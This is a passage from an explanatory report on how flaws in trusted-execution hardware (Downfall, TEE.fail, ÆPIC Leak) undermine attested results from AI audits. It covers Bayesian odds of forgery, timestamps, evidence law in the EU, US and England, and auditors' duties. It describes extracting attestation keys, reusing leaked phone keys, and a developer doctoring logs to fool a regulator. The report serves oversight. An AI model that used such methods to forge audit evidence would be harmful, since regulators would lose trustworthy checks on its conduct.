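Moghimi reported Downfall to Intel on August 24, 2022, and it stayed under embargo for 349 days. Suppose the developer had run the March query in March 2023, in an SGX enclave on an affected server. The regulator could not have required a fix, because Intel had not released one, but anyone who knew about Downfall could have attacked the enclave.

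It is uncertain when anyone first knew about the flaw. The *Smith v. Intel complaint* (2023), a class action by buyers of Intel processors, alleges that Intel had known about it since 2018. According to TechSpot's *Intel knew about Downfall CPU vulnerability*, the plaintiffs say that Intel received two separate reports that year. One early public warning came from the hardware enthusiast Alexander Yee, according to the summary of the complaint in *Class Action Alleges Intel Sold Billions of Defective CPUs with Security Flaws*. These are allegations, and a warning about a group of instructions is far less than a working attack, but it could have shown an attacker where to look five years before Intel disclosed the flaw.

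Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* reports data from the research institute RAND on how often a second person finds a secret flaw. For one collection of flaws, the chance was 5.7 percent within a year and less than 1 percent within 90 days. In *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, Herr and Ablon (2017) caution that the percentage depends heavily on the interval. They put the average life of a secret flaw and its exploit at 6.9 years. At RAND's one-year rate, the chance that someone else found Downfall during the embargo was roughly 1 in 18.

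That estimate is rough. RAND's collection was small, and its figures cover only flaws that became public, so they miss attackers who found a flaw and kept quiet. They also predate language models that can search for flaws, which may have made repeat discoveries more common. Researchers who study the same parts of a processor can also find the same flaw at almost the same time. Van Bulck and colleagues recount that two teams independently reported Foreshadow to Intel, on January 3 and January 23, 2018. But the regulator is worried about one particular developer, and the chance that this developer found the flaw is much lower than the chance that anyone in the world did.

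Many machines also remain exposed after disclosure. SGX.Fail (Van Schaik et al.) measured how quickly six motherboard vendors released BIOS updates for six SGX flaws. The vendors' median times ranged from 25 days at HP to 125 days at Lenovo, with a middle value of 52 days.

The same study describes an attack in this period. Intel disclosed ÆPIC Leak, a flaw that lets software read secrets from enclaves, on August 9, 2022, but affected machines still had trusted status two months later. The researchers bought an affected server, used it to join the Secret blockchain, and extracted both the network's shared seed and the server's attestation key. They concluded that users should assume all existing transactions on the chain were no longer private.

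That rule makes sense for secrets, because one undetected theft of the seed exposes every transaction, but it would be too strict for audit results, which can be correct even if somebody could have forged them.

### Evidence of real attacks

The forged Intel quotes described so far all came from researchers. Google found no evidence that anyone had used EntrySign or the TDX migration flaw against its customers. In 2018, Intel said it knew of no reports of real-world attacks using Foreshadow. The cloud company Fly.io told its customers in *Downfall Announcement* that it had no evidence anyone had exploited Downfall and doubted that anyone had.

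These statements are less reassuring because attacks don't usually leave traces. According to Van Bulck and colleagues, Foreshadow leaves no traces in typical log files, and an attacker who controls the kernel can edit the logs anyway. Moghimi writes that a Downfall attack looks mostly like ordinary software. Monitoring the processor's performance counters could in theory detect it, but standard antivirus software cannot. If a host would notice only one attack in 20, hearing of no attack lowers the odds that one happened by just 5 percent.

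Some attacks on the hardware leave more evidence. SecurityWeek reported that the Battering RAM device can avoid detection while installed in a server, but an inspector who opened the case before it was removed might find it. Shen and Qin describe two ways to extract the root seed from EPYC Milan. One burns the attacker's public key into the chip, a permanent change that an investigator might be able to find later. The other recovers the seed bit by bit through a side channel.

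The clearest evidence that people misuse stolen attestation keys comes from Android phones. Some apps use attestation to detect modified phones and refuse to run on them. Guardsquare's *Bypassing the Key Attestation API with Remote Devices* (2026) explains that keys leak when manufacturers expose them in firmware packages or when someone breaks into a phone's TEE. Other people then load the keys onto modified phones, which pass as genuine.

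Google publishes a list of revoked keys, and *Trust but verify attestation with revocation* (Barnes and Willden, 2019) gives suspected extraction by an attacker as one reason for revoking a key. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* cites community reports that traded keys often last only days to a couple of weeks. Widespread reuse reveals that they have leaked. To avoid this, some developers of phone-modification tools keep the key on one device, which answers attestation requests over the network, so that nobody else can copy the key and report it.

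This doesn't show how often server results are forged, because phone manufacturers let many phones share a key and some mishandled those keys. It does show that people will use a stolen attestation key to get something they want. Regulators could catch a careless forger by comparing records. If two developers each submit results that they say came from their own server, but the same chip signed both, at least one of them needs to explain why.

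### What a timestamp can rule out

Since an attack may leave no trace on the machine, the regulator benefits from independent proof that the result file existed by a certain date. A timestamping authority or a public append-only log can provide it. The authority signs the file's digest together with the time. The log adds the digest to a list that anyone can copy, so readers may notice if its operator backdates or removes an entry.

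Let T be the recorded date and F the first date on which the developer could have used the flaw to forge a result. Then

`T < F: the developer did not use this flaw to forge the result`

`T ≥ F: the record does not settle the question`

Suppose the developer put the digest of the attested result in a public log on April 1, 2025. Someone who learned how to extract keys only when TEE.fail was published in October 2025 can't have forged that result. But a developer who had worked out the attack privately by March could have forged the result and logged it on April 1, and the date in the log would still be correct.

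The regulator usually doesn't know F. She knows when researchers disclosed the flaw, and so when the attack became available to everyone, but not when this developer first had it. An early log entry therefore reduces the number of possible forgers, but not to zero. Without an independent record, she has to consider everyone who could have forged the result up to the day she received it.

A digest also hides the contents of the report, so a developer could log several reports with different counts and later reveal only the most convenient one. The regulator can prevent this by allowing one entry per audit or by collecting the report itself the same day. Timestamps also depend on signatures, so someone has to renew them if the record must last for decades.

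### An illustrative calculation

The regulator can express her doubt as odds. All the probabilities in this calculation are invented for illustration.

Let q be the chance that a non-compliant developer could and would produce a favorable attested result. In the running example, a non-compliant developer is one whose agent made at least one unapproved payment in March. Assume that a compliant developer always gets a favorable result. Bayes' rule then gives

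`odds after = odds before × P(result | compliant) / P(result | non-compliant)`

`odds after = odds before × 1/q`

Before the audit, the regulator thinks compliance is four times as likely as non-compliance, so she starts with odds of 4 to 1.

| Situation | q | Odds of compliance after the result | Chance that the result is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| No practical attack known | 0.0001 | 40,000 to 1 | 0.0025% |
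| Neutral host, remote attack unlikely | 0.01 | 400 to 1 | 0.25% |
| Developer holds the machine, cheap physical attack exists | 0.2 | 20 to 1 | 4.8% |
| Every non-compliant developer would forge a result | 1 | 4 to 1 | 20% |

When q rises from 0.0001 to 0.2, the odds of compliance given the audit result fall by a factor of 2,000. They are still five times what they were before the audit, so a regulator who discards the result loses information.

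Her conclusion also depends on her starting odds. If an informant had already made her suspicious and she began at 1 to 1, a result with q = 0.2 would bring her only to 5 to 1, leaving a 1 in 6 chance that it was false.

A log entry can change the value she should use. If a result comes from the developer's own server and has no independent date, she might choose 0.2, because TEE.fail is now public and cheap. If a public log recorded the result in April 2025, the forger would have needed the technique before it was published, so she might choose 0.01. That gives odds of 400 to 1 instead of 20 to 1.

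So far the calculation has assumed that the logs are genuine, but q should include every way to get a false result. Suppose a non-compliant developer has a 5 percent chance of succeeding with doctored logs, independently of the hardware. With a 20 percent chance of forgery through the hardware, the total is

`q = 1 − (1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.24`

The odds are then about 17 to 1. If the chance of a hardware forgery is only 0.01, they are 67 to 1, and at 0.0001 they are 80 to 1. A hardware flaw that raises the chance of forgery from 0.0001 to 0.01 would therefore make little difference to this audit, because doctoring the logs was always easier.

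### What moves q

Physical custody matters a lot when the attack requires access to the memory slots. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes Google's data centers as having armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control. Installing an interposer there would involve several people, any of whom might talk. According to the essay, software attacks by insiders are quieter. For example, a single employee with enough access might tamper with the firmware or insert code into the hardware description tables that the host gives a virtual machine at startup.

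The regulator also needs evidence that the machine was in the data center. According to the essay, a TDX report from Google's cloud has no Google signature that ties the chip to Google's buildings. Google publishes its firmware, so someone could run it in a basement and get a report that looks the same. Microsoft's Azure includes an endorsement from the operator. *Mind the Gap* describes a protocol that combines the chip maker's root of trust with one from the data center's operator. If the regulator has neither an endorsement nor the cloud company's confirmation that it owns the chip, she should use the q for a machine in the developer's possession.

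Recording the approved server's identity before the audit also lowers q, because it rules out keys from other chips. The *Attestation compatibility guide* from GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, recommends that apps do the same with individual phones.

In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) argues that physical access is exactly the threat enclaves are supposed to resist, although Intel and AMD exclude it from their threat models. The regulator doesn't have to settle that dispute to estimate q, because any attack the developer could have carried out counts.

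The motive to forge a report depends on the alternatives as well as the stakes. A-SIT Plus considers leaked phone keys a poor fit for criminals who spread malware widely, because phishing is cheaper, and most useful to people who control the device. A dishonest developer would make a similar comparison. If altering the logs is easier than extracting a key, the developer will probably alter the logs, even after a serious hardware break. If the regulator had the logs' digests recorded in advance, forging the report may be the only option left. Protecting the logs better therefore makes the hardware a more attractive target, even though it lowers the total q.

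Forgery tends to require less skill over time. Moghimi took two weeks to turn Downfall into an attack that stole encryption keys from OpenSSL. Shen and Qin had to reverse engineer AMD's firmware before they could attack EPYC Milan, but they have since published the code for the complete attack. A forger would have needed exceptional skill to fake a Milan result that a public log recorded in 2022, but not to fake one that first appears today.

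The value of q also depends on the type of break. A memory leak that exposes no keys leaves q unchanged, while a stolen key can raise it for any result that has no independent date.

Corroboration from outside the machine lowers q because the forger has to defeat it as well. In the March example, the regulator could ask the payment company how many payments left the agent's account and compare that number with the approvals on file. She could also have the audit run on a second host. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that integrity improves as more operators run the same workload, because one honest operator who gets a different answer is enough to reveal a problem. If the chance of forgery is 0.2 on each of two independent hosts, the chance of forging both results is

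`q = 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04`

and the odds rise from 20 to 1 to 100 to 1. Two servers in the developer's own building would add almost nothing, since someone who can extract a key from one can do the same to the other. Every additional host is also another place from which the logs could leak.

### Can anyone know q?

These probabilities are guesses. No one has counted forged audit results, and a count would miss the successful forgeries. RAND's data cover the discovery of flaws, which is only one of the things a forger needs. A developer challenging the regulator's decision could fairly ask why she used 0.01 rather than 0.03, and the regulator would have no good answer.

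But she rarely needs such an exact value. If she starts at odds of 4 to 1 and will rely on a result only at 100 to 1 or better, then q must be at most 4/100, or 0.04. She only has to decide whether a non-compliant developer had more than a 1 in 25 chance of producing the result. In many cases, that is clear from who held the machine and when the result was recorded.

Rough values are also enough to decide which old results to re-examine first. Consider two results from developers whom the regulator trusted equally beforehand:

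| Result | Plausible range of q | Odds of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Host confirmed by the cloud company, logged before disclosure | 0.001 to 0.02 | 200 to 1 up to 4,000 to 1 |
| Developer's own server, no independent date | 0.05 to 0.5 | 8 to 1 up to 80 to 1 |

The ranges don't overlap, so wherever the true values fall within them, the result from the developer's own server deserves attention first. If the ranges overlapped, the regulator would need more evidence about custody or dates to rank the results.

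Some risks cannot be estimated but affect all results alike. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of how the two fields interact, notes that the design of attestation does not prevent a chip maker and a spy agency from jointly producing valid reports for a false machine. If the regulator adds the same small amount to every q for this possibility, the order of her list does not change.

The odds themselves can change a great deal, though, when q is very small. Adding 0.01 to a q of 0.2 lowers the odds from 20 to 1 to about 19 to 1, but adding it to a q of 0.0001 lowers them from 40,000 to 1 to about 400 to 1. A q of 0.0001 means that only one non-compliant developer in 10,000 could and would get a false result past the regulator. She would struggle to justify a figure that low for any attested result, even one from a machine with no known flaw, because researchers have found serious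 flaws in this hardware so often.

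## Does the law still accept a signature after its hardware is found to be flawed?

Suppose the regulator relies on the developer's April 2025 result, and someone later challenges her decision in court. In the European Union, the United States and England, an electronic record doesn't automatically lose its legal value when researchers find a flaw in the hardware that signed it. But a court may give the record less weight because of the flaw, and in some proceedings the flaw changes who has to prove that the machine worked.

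### Valid at the time of signing

The European Union regulates electronic signatures under *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), known as eIDAS. Under Article 25, a court may not refuse a signature as evidence solely because it is electronic or is not a qualified signature, the highest grade. A qualified signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. Making one requires a certified signing device, such as a chip card, and a qualified certificate, which links the signing key to the signer and comes from a state-supervised provider.

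A qualified signature passes validation under Article 32 of the European Union regulation only if, among other things, its certificate was valid at the time of signing. If a manager at the developer signs a letter in April and the issuer revokes her certificate in November, the letter still passes this test. Article 28 supports this reading, because a revoked certificate loses its validity from the moment of revocation, not earlier. This is close to the regulator judging a result by the collateral that was current when the result was signed.

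Britain kept the same wording after it left the EU. In the EU, an amendment that has applied since May 20, 2024 added Article 32a. Better Regulation's *Requirements for the validation of advanced electronic signatures based on qualified certificates* (2024) shows that this article extends the test to signatures that have a qualified certificate but don't come from a certified device.

Article 32 also incorporates the requirements of Article 26, including that the signer must have been able, with a high level of confidence, to keep the signing key under their sole control. Once a hardware flaw is found, an opponent could argue that nobody had sole control of a key that others could extract. The manager could reply that she had good reason to be confident in April. The regulation doesn't settle whether a flaw that nobody had yet discovered counts against her.

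A verifier who opens the letter ten years later also has to establish when the manager signed it and what the certificate's status was then. Under Article 34, only qualified providers may offer qualified preservation services, and they must use methods that can extend a signature's trustworthiness beyond its "technological validity period". In practice, a provider keeps the certificates and revocation data with the signed file and adds new timestamps before the old cryptography becomes weak. Preservation does not protect against a forgery that was already in the file when the provider received it. Under Article 41, the date on a qualified timestamp is presumed accurate, so anyone who disputes it has to disprove it.

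### Keys that were suspect before their revocation

A certificate issuer often learns that a key was stolen some time after the theft. RFC 5280, the Internet Engineering Task Force's standard for certificates and revocation lists, therefore allows two dates for each revoked certificate. The revocation date records when the issuer processed the revocation. The optional invalidity date records when the key was compromised or the certificate otherwise became invalid, as far as the issuer knows or suspects. It may be earlier than the dates of revocation lists the issuer has already published.

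Suppose Intel revokes the certificate for the developer's server on November 9, 2025, and gives October 1 as the invalidity date. A result independently timestamped October 20 predates the revocation, but the key was already suspect by then. The April result predates both dates. If the list contained only the revocation date, the regulator would have no reason to treat the two results differently.

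The invalidity date can reflect only what the issuer knows. Intel could date the misuse it had found, but not an earlier theft that nobody had reported. RFC 5280 also makes the field non-critical, so software may ignore it, and some does. As a workaround, Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, asks issuers to move the revocation date itself back when they find that a key was compromised earlier. Mozilla acknowledges that this departs from the best practice in RFC 5280.

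Backdating helps a browser that checks only the revocation date, but it could mislead a regulator who compares the archived November list with a later one. She would find that the official revocation date had changed, and might wrongly conclude that she had accepted a result from a revoked key. The two-date method avoids this by recording the revocation separately from what the issuer later learned.

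It is also unclear how an invalidity date fits with eIDAS. A certificate legally loses its validity only when it is revoked, so an earlier invalidity date wouldn't change whether the certificate was valid at signing. But it would be good evidence that someone other than the signer may have had the key.

### The Estonian identity cards

The closest precedent comes from Estonia, where people use the chips in their identity cards to log in to public services, vote and sign contracts. In 2017, researchers found that the chips had generated some weak keys. An attacker could compute the private key from the public one without touching the card or knowing its PIN, although the attack was expensive.

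An international research team told the Estonian Information System Authority (RIA) about the ID-card flaw on August 30, according to the Estonian bank LHV's *Important information for ID-card users*. RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017) reports that the flaw affected around 800,000 cards, held by more than half of the country's 1.3 million people. The affected cards were issued from October 16, 2014, to October 26, 2017, and possibly earlier, according to Global Voices' *Identity Theft Risk Prompts Estonia to Block the Certificates* (2017).

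Estonia suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards at midnight at the end of November 3, a deadline SEB's *Eight steps to renew ID-card certificates* (2017) had given the bank's customers. The cards remained valid as physical identification, but their owners could no longer use them to log in or sign. Most owners didn't need a new card, because RIA and its partners had written a software update that gave the existing chips new keys of a different type. Owners could install it from home until the end of March 2018. By December 8, about 330,000 cards had the update. RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* later put the total at 494,000. Most of the remaining cards had not been used electronically for a year.

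*Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*, by the Estonian technology company Cybernetica, explains why the signatures people had already made kept their value. Legally binding signatures in Estonia have always carried a timestamp, so a signer can show that a signature existed before information about the flaw became available. The regulator can make the same comparison of dates with a public log. As with the log, the dates can't rule out forgery by someone who found the flaw privately before August 2017. They are also less help with signatures from the 65 days between the researchers' warning and the suspension, when the cards still worked and a growing number of people knew about the flaw.

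Estonian officials directly addressed past signatures in a separate case involving nearly 12,500 cards. ID.ee's *The PBGB will replace nearly 12,500 ID-cards* reports that the manufacturer had generated some private keys outside the chip, so whoever generated them could have used the card's electronic functions without the card or its PIN. The authorities decided to invalidate the certificates, but Margus Arm, who led RIA's work on electronic identity, said he knew of no misuse and that "all transactions made and signatures given with the cards are legal and valid", including votes in elections.

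This smaller case is the better comparison for a stolen attestation key, because somebody outside the hardware could have had a working copy. Estonia cancelled the keys for future use but did not invalidate the signatures already made with them. The regulator can do the same, but Arm's reassurance about misuse would mean less in her case. A forged signature on an Estonian contract usually harms the cardholder, who will complain on discovering it, whereas a forged audit result benefits the machine's owner, who is best placed to notice it but has no reason to report it.

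### Why an attestation report is not a qualified signature

An attestation report is not automatically a qualified signature, however strong its cryptography. Under eIDAS, only a natural person can be a signatory. A company uses an electronic seal, which can also be qualified. The certificates behind an attestation report identify a processor, not a person or a company, and Intel and AMD don't issue them as qualified certificates. The developer therefore can't claim the report has the legal force of a handwritten signature, or rely on Article 32 to keep it valid after the hardware is broken.

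Under Article 46, which covers electronic documents in general, a court in the EU still can't refuse the report merely because it is electronic. The court can decide for itself what the report proves.

The developer could add a qualified seal and a qualified timestamp to the file. Under eIDAS, a court would presume that the file came from the developer, that nobody had altered it since, and that the date was right. These presumptions would make it hard for the developer to disown the count of zero, but they would not show that the count was true, because a company can put a genuine seal on a forged report.

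EU law has changed recently, so anyone who relies on these provisions should check the European Union's consolidated text, whose current version dates from October 18, 2024. A later measure, which *Recognition of qualified validation services* summarizes, specifies technical standards for services that validate qualified signatures and seals, but it does not apply to attestation reports.

### How US courts authenticate a machine's output

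In a US federal court, a party that offers a record has to authenticate it by giving the court enough evidence to support a finding that the record is what the party claims. Under Rule 901(b)(9) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party can authenticate the output of a process or system by describing the process and showing that it produces an accurate result. Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify such a record in writing, so nobody has to testify in court just to authenticate it.

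For the April result, an engineer could explain how the signed report ties the count to the query program and how the certificates lead back to Intel. If the other side pointed out that TEE.fail lets someone forge all of this, the engineer could add evidence about who had access to the server. The standard is low, and the party offering the record doesn't have to rule out every possible forgery.

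*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, examines 19 federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 that discuss authentication under the rule. In 12 of them, the court found the evidence admissible or potentially admissible. In the other seven, it excluded the evidence or should have. The party offering the evidence had used Rule 901(b)(9) in only two cases. Parties more often authenticated a system's output through witnesses who knew the system.

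In one of these opinions, a court in Mississippi held that records of a UPS truck's movements were not self-authenticating, because the accompanying certifications didn't address the accuracy of the system. A developer who submitted only Intel's certificates could face the same difficulty, since those certificates cover only the key.

According to the essay, such cases confuse whether a record is authentic, meaning that it really came from the system, with whether it is correct. An authentic record can still be wrong. The official note to Rule 902(13) keeps these questions separate by allowing an opponent to object that the information is unreliable even when the certification is in order. Rule 702 requires a party offering an expert's opinion to show that the opinion is more likely than not based on sufficient facts and reliable methods. The rule doesn't clearly apply when a party submits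 a machine's conclusion without an expert.

### The unfinished US rule on AI evidence

A proposed Rule 707 would close that gap. The first version covered all "machine-generated" evidence that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person, and held it to Rule 702's standards. Public comment ran from August 15, 2025, to February 16, 2026. On May 7, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, narrowed the proposal to artificial intelligence but decided not to advance it yet.

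The redrafted rule would normally require an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced its output. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The party offering the evidence would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

Whether this would apply to an audit depends on the program. The March query only counts payments without a recorded approval, so it may not meet the draft's definition of artificial intelligence. A language model that reads each conversation and judges whether a human approved the payment almost certainly would. Under the draft's explanatory note, courts should consider whether the output can be reproduced and whether the other side has enough information about how the process works. Both conditions are harder to meet in a confidential audit, because the other side can read the published program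 but can't run it on the logs.

The proposal's prospects are poor. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee that oversees the advisory committee sent it back for further study in June 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest possible start more than three years away, and the Texas Law Review essay gives December 2029. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from the lawyers' group LCJ, refers to a symposium scheduled for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. States can adopt their own rules, and Utah's Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence took effect on March 6, 2026, according to Utah Courts' *Rules of Evidence* (2026).

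The advisory committee has also drafted a rule on deepfakes and is holding it in case courts need it. An opponent who alleges that an item is an AI fabrication would first have to present evidence that could support a finding of fabrication. Only then would the other side have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. The draft covers fabrications by generative AI, so a quote signed with a stolen key would fall outside it.

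Its explanatory note nevertheless cites a useful precedent, *United States v. Peterson* (2019), in which a federal appeals court approved the exclusion of a demonstration of how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in that case. A developer could cite the decision if the regulator's only argument was that researchers had once forged an Intel quote. The regulator would have a stronger argument if she showed that this developer had the server in its own building, that the server used the vulnerable type of memory, and that no independent record of the result existed before the attack became public.

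### The English presumption that computers work

English criminal courts presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that if one party shows that the software may not have been working correctly, the other party has to prove that it was.

The law used to be much stricter. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a court could not admit a statement produced by a computer as evidence of a fact unless the party offering it showed that the computer had been operating properly at all relevant times, or that any fault had not affected the accuracy of the contents. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended repealing the section, and the repeal took effect in 2000. The Law Gazette reports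 that the Post Office had wanted the change.

Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters, the people who run local post office branches, of theft, fraud and false accounting. The main evidence was data from Horizon, the Post Office's faulty accounting system. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that there were only 90 convictions in the previous 11 years. An Act of Parliament quashed the Horizon convictions on May 24, 2024.

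The presumption wasn't the only cause of these convictions, but it put the burden on the wrong party. A subpostmaster had to produce evidence that Horizon might be wrong, even though the Post Office controlled the system and the information about its faults. A regulator would face a similar imbalance if she had to show what went wrong inside a server the developer owned.

She would have one advantage over the subpostmasters, because chip makers publish the flaws in their chips. If the developer relied on the April result in an English criminal case, she could point to Intel's advisories and to the version numbers in the report, which show that the server lacked the fixes. That might be enough to make the developer prove that the machine had worked. The presumption may not matter if the suspicion is that someone stole the key, because the processor may have worked exactly as Intel designed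 it while somebody signed a false report on another computer.

### Attempts at reform in England

Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on the presumption. It proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, such as the output of accounting programs or automated fraud detection, and to exclude what a device merely records, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. The reform would probably cover an audit program's count but might not cover the agent's logs, even though an error in the logs would make the count wrong too.

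In February 2026, the legal charity JUSTICE briefed Parliament on an amendment that would set conditions for admitting computer evidence in criminal cases (JUSTICE, *Victims and Courts Bill*, 2026). In the debate on March 10, the government seemed to prefer working through the rules of court procedure (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Peers welcomed some progress but complained that the presumption itself would stay. Lord Beamish, who has campaigned for the subpostmasters, said the government had put the reform in the "too hard to deal with" category. Baroness Kidron asked how people could challenge computer evidence without proper access to the system that produced it.

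The bill is now the Victims and Courts Act 2026, according to the UK Parliament. In June, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026) changed the rules on case management and help for witnesses, but added nothing about computer evidence to those rules. The presumption therefore appears to have survived into late 2026. Both the ministry's consultation and JUSTICE's amendment concerned criminal cases, so they might not have helped in a civil court dispute about a regulator's decision anyway.

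### Admissibility and weight

Admissibility is whether a court may consider a piece of evidence, and weight is how much the court relies on it. A disclosed hardware flaw will usually affect weight. US courts generally treat evidence as relevant if it makes a fact that matters more or less probable, and a result that somebody could have forged can still do that.

The odds from the earlier calculation illustrate the difference. Suppose a civil court has to decide whether the developer complied, and the other evidence leaves it at odds of 1 to 2. As before, q is a non-compliant developer's chance of producing a favorable result:

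`q = 0.01: 1/2 × 1/0.01 = 50, so 50 to 1 for compliance`

`q = 0.2:  1/2 × 1/0.2 = 2.5, so 2.5 to 1 for compliance`

`q = 0.5:  1/2 × 1/0.5 = 1, so even odds`

The court could admit the result at all three values of q. Under a "more likely than not" standard, the result is enough for the developer to win at a q of 0.01 or 0.2, but not at 0.5. Judges don't normally calculate like this, but the arithmetic shows why a flaw can change the outcome without making the evidence inadmissible.

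A flaw can also make a result inadmissible where the law sets a minimum level of reliability. A US judge might exclude an expert's opinion under Rule 702 if it rested entirely on a report from a machine whose key was known to have leaked. Under the old section 69, an English court would have excluded the April result unless the developer could show that the missing fixes made no difference to the count. This rule would have burdened honest developers too, because nobody can show that a machine had no undiscovered flaws.

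It is unclear whether any court or regulator has ruled on an attestation report from a TEE. The Texas Law Review essay describes evidence including bank records, phone data, GPS logs, screenshots and an Apple AirTag, but no attestation report. The essay covers only federal opinions that discuss Rule 901(b)(9), so a ruling could exist elsewhere. Until a court publishes one, lawyers on both sides must argue from cases about ordinary computers, in which the machine's owner usually had no reason to break into it.

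## What should an auditor do with results from an affected platform?

An auditor may have to act as soon as a flaw becomes public, without waiting for somebody to bring a dispute as a court does, because people may already be relying on the result. Financial auditors and testing laboratories have long had rules for similar situations, such as when new facts emerge about accounts an auditor has already approved, or when an instrument turns out to have been faulty.

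### Duties after the report is out

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of US public companies. Its standard *AS 2905* doesn't require auditors to keep investigating after they issue a report. But if they learn of something they would have looked into during the audit, they must find out whether the information is reliable and whether the facts existed on the date of the report. They must then act if the facts would have affected the report and people who rely on it, or are likely to, would consider those facts important.

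The auditor usually starts by advising the client to inform the people relying on the audit report. If the client can quickly work out the effect on its accounts, it issues revised ones. If that will take a long investigation, it first warns readers not to rely on the old accounts. If the client refuses, the auditor tells its board of directors, then the regulators and everyone the auditor knows is relying on the report. The auditor's notice should be precise and factual, without comments on anyone's conduct or motives.

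The international standard, ISA 560, sets a lower threshold. New Zealand's edition, XRB's *ISA (NZ) 560* (2011), requires the auditor to raise a new fact with management if it "may have caused" the auditor to amend the report. If management corrects the accounts, the auditor's new report has to mention the earlier one and point readers to an explanation of the change.

A hardware flaw casts doubt on the evidence for a result but doesn't show that the result is wrong. The closest American rule is a new version of the PCAOB's *AS 2901*, which takes effect on December 15, 2026. It applies when auditors find that they did not have enough appropriate evidence for their opinion. They must either obtain more evidence or take the steps in AS 2905 to prevent further reliance on the report. The standard covers shortcomings in the auditor's own work, and using a server with an undiscovered flaw isn't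 necessarily a shortcoming. An auditor with results from such a server still has the same two options.

Laboratories follow ISO/IEC 17025, whose clause 7.10 covers work that fails to meet requirements, for example because an instrument was outside its limits. The laboratory has to assess how serious the problem is, including its effect on earlier results, and decide whether the work is still acceptable. Where necessary, it repeats the work, notifies customers and recalls its reports. A laboratory can sometimes correct old readings, for instance if a scale always read 2 percent too high, but an auditor can't correct a count that somebody may have forged, because the true number could be anything.

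Under each of these duties, the auditor or laboratory first identifies the affected results, then judges whether the problem is material (important enough to change a reader's decision), informs the people who relied on the results, and finally confirms, qualifies or withdraws each result.

### Historical and revoked validations

The US program for validating cryptographic modules shows how to publish such decisions. A cryptographic module is hardware or software that performs tasks such as encryption and signing. US federal agencies need validated modules to protect sensitive information. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the program with Canada's cybersecurity agency. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025), when the two agencies learn of a flaw in a validated module, they investigate it with the testing laboratory, then revoke the validation,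 add a caveat to its public entry, or take no action.

The public list also distinguishes revoked validations from historical ones. According to NIST's *Validated Modules*, nobody may cite a revoked validation to show compliance. A validation becomes historical because it is more than five years old or the program's requirements have changed. Agencies should not put a historical module into a new system, but they may keep using it in an existing one after assessing the risk.

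A cryptographic module can be labeled historical even if no one has found a flaw in it. NIST scheduled every validation under the older FIPS 140-2 standard to become historical by September 21, 2026. In July, 285 modules were still under review for the newer standard and another 234 were in laboratory testing, according to FedRAMP, the program that authorizes cloud services for federal agencies. FedRAMP told users whose replacement module was not yet approved that they could keep the historical one if they recorded it as a risk or vulnerability.

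An auditor who publishes the status of old results should distinguish platforms with a known flaw from those that are only out of support. Intel's OutOfDate status can mean either, so copying it would make a result from a machine that is only out of support look as doubtful as one from a vulnerable machine.

### No rules yet for AI audits

None of these rules was written for AI audits, and no AI audit regime appears to accept attested results yet. Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that current audits rely on contracts or manual processes. Akkus and Rimac describe regulatory audits in which human experts examine the confidential material themselves. There also appears to be no official rule on when an auditor must reissue an attested result. Imamura requires an audit to be rerun after the vendor revokes the platform version, but only as part of his own proposed design.

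### Finding the affected results

The auditor can find most of the affected results by searching the saved attestation reports for the processor models, version numbers and settings that the chip maker lists as vulnerable. If someone has stolen a key, the auditor can search for the serial number of its certificate. The auditor can also limit a withdrawal to certain versions, much as NIST removes only the vulnerable version of a module from a validation after the vendor has fixed the flaw.

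Some results depend on others. When NIST moves a cryptographic module to its historical list, it also moves the modules that embed it. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, a separate attestation shows that a compressed model came from the original. If a flaw affects only the machine that compressed the model, the audit score still applies to the compressed version, but readers can no longer be sure which model that version came from.

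The affected machine may also be different from the one a customer uses. In Imamura's design, an audit run on one type of hardware can cover software running on another, or on an ordinary server with no TEE. A customer whose servers have no known flaw may therefore still be relying on a doubtful result, so the auditor has to search for affected results by the machine that ran the audit.

One result can cover any number of copies of a program, so the auditor may not know everyone who relies on it. Financial auditors have the same problem with investors, and the PCAOB accepts that notifying a regulator is often the only practical way to reach them. If the result is in an append-only log, nobody can delete it, so the auditor has to add a notice of withdrawal. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, however, a service downloads the audit's attestation from the log when it starts and passes it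 on to users, so a service that started before the withdrawal would keep presenting the old score.

### Deciding what to do with each result

For each affected result, the auditor can ask four questions:

1. Could the flaw have changed or forged the result, or could it only have exposed data?
2. Did the developer hold the machine, or did a neutral host?
3. Does an independent record show that the result existed before the flaw became public?
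4. Do the inputs survive, so that someone can run the audit again?

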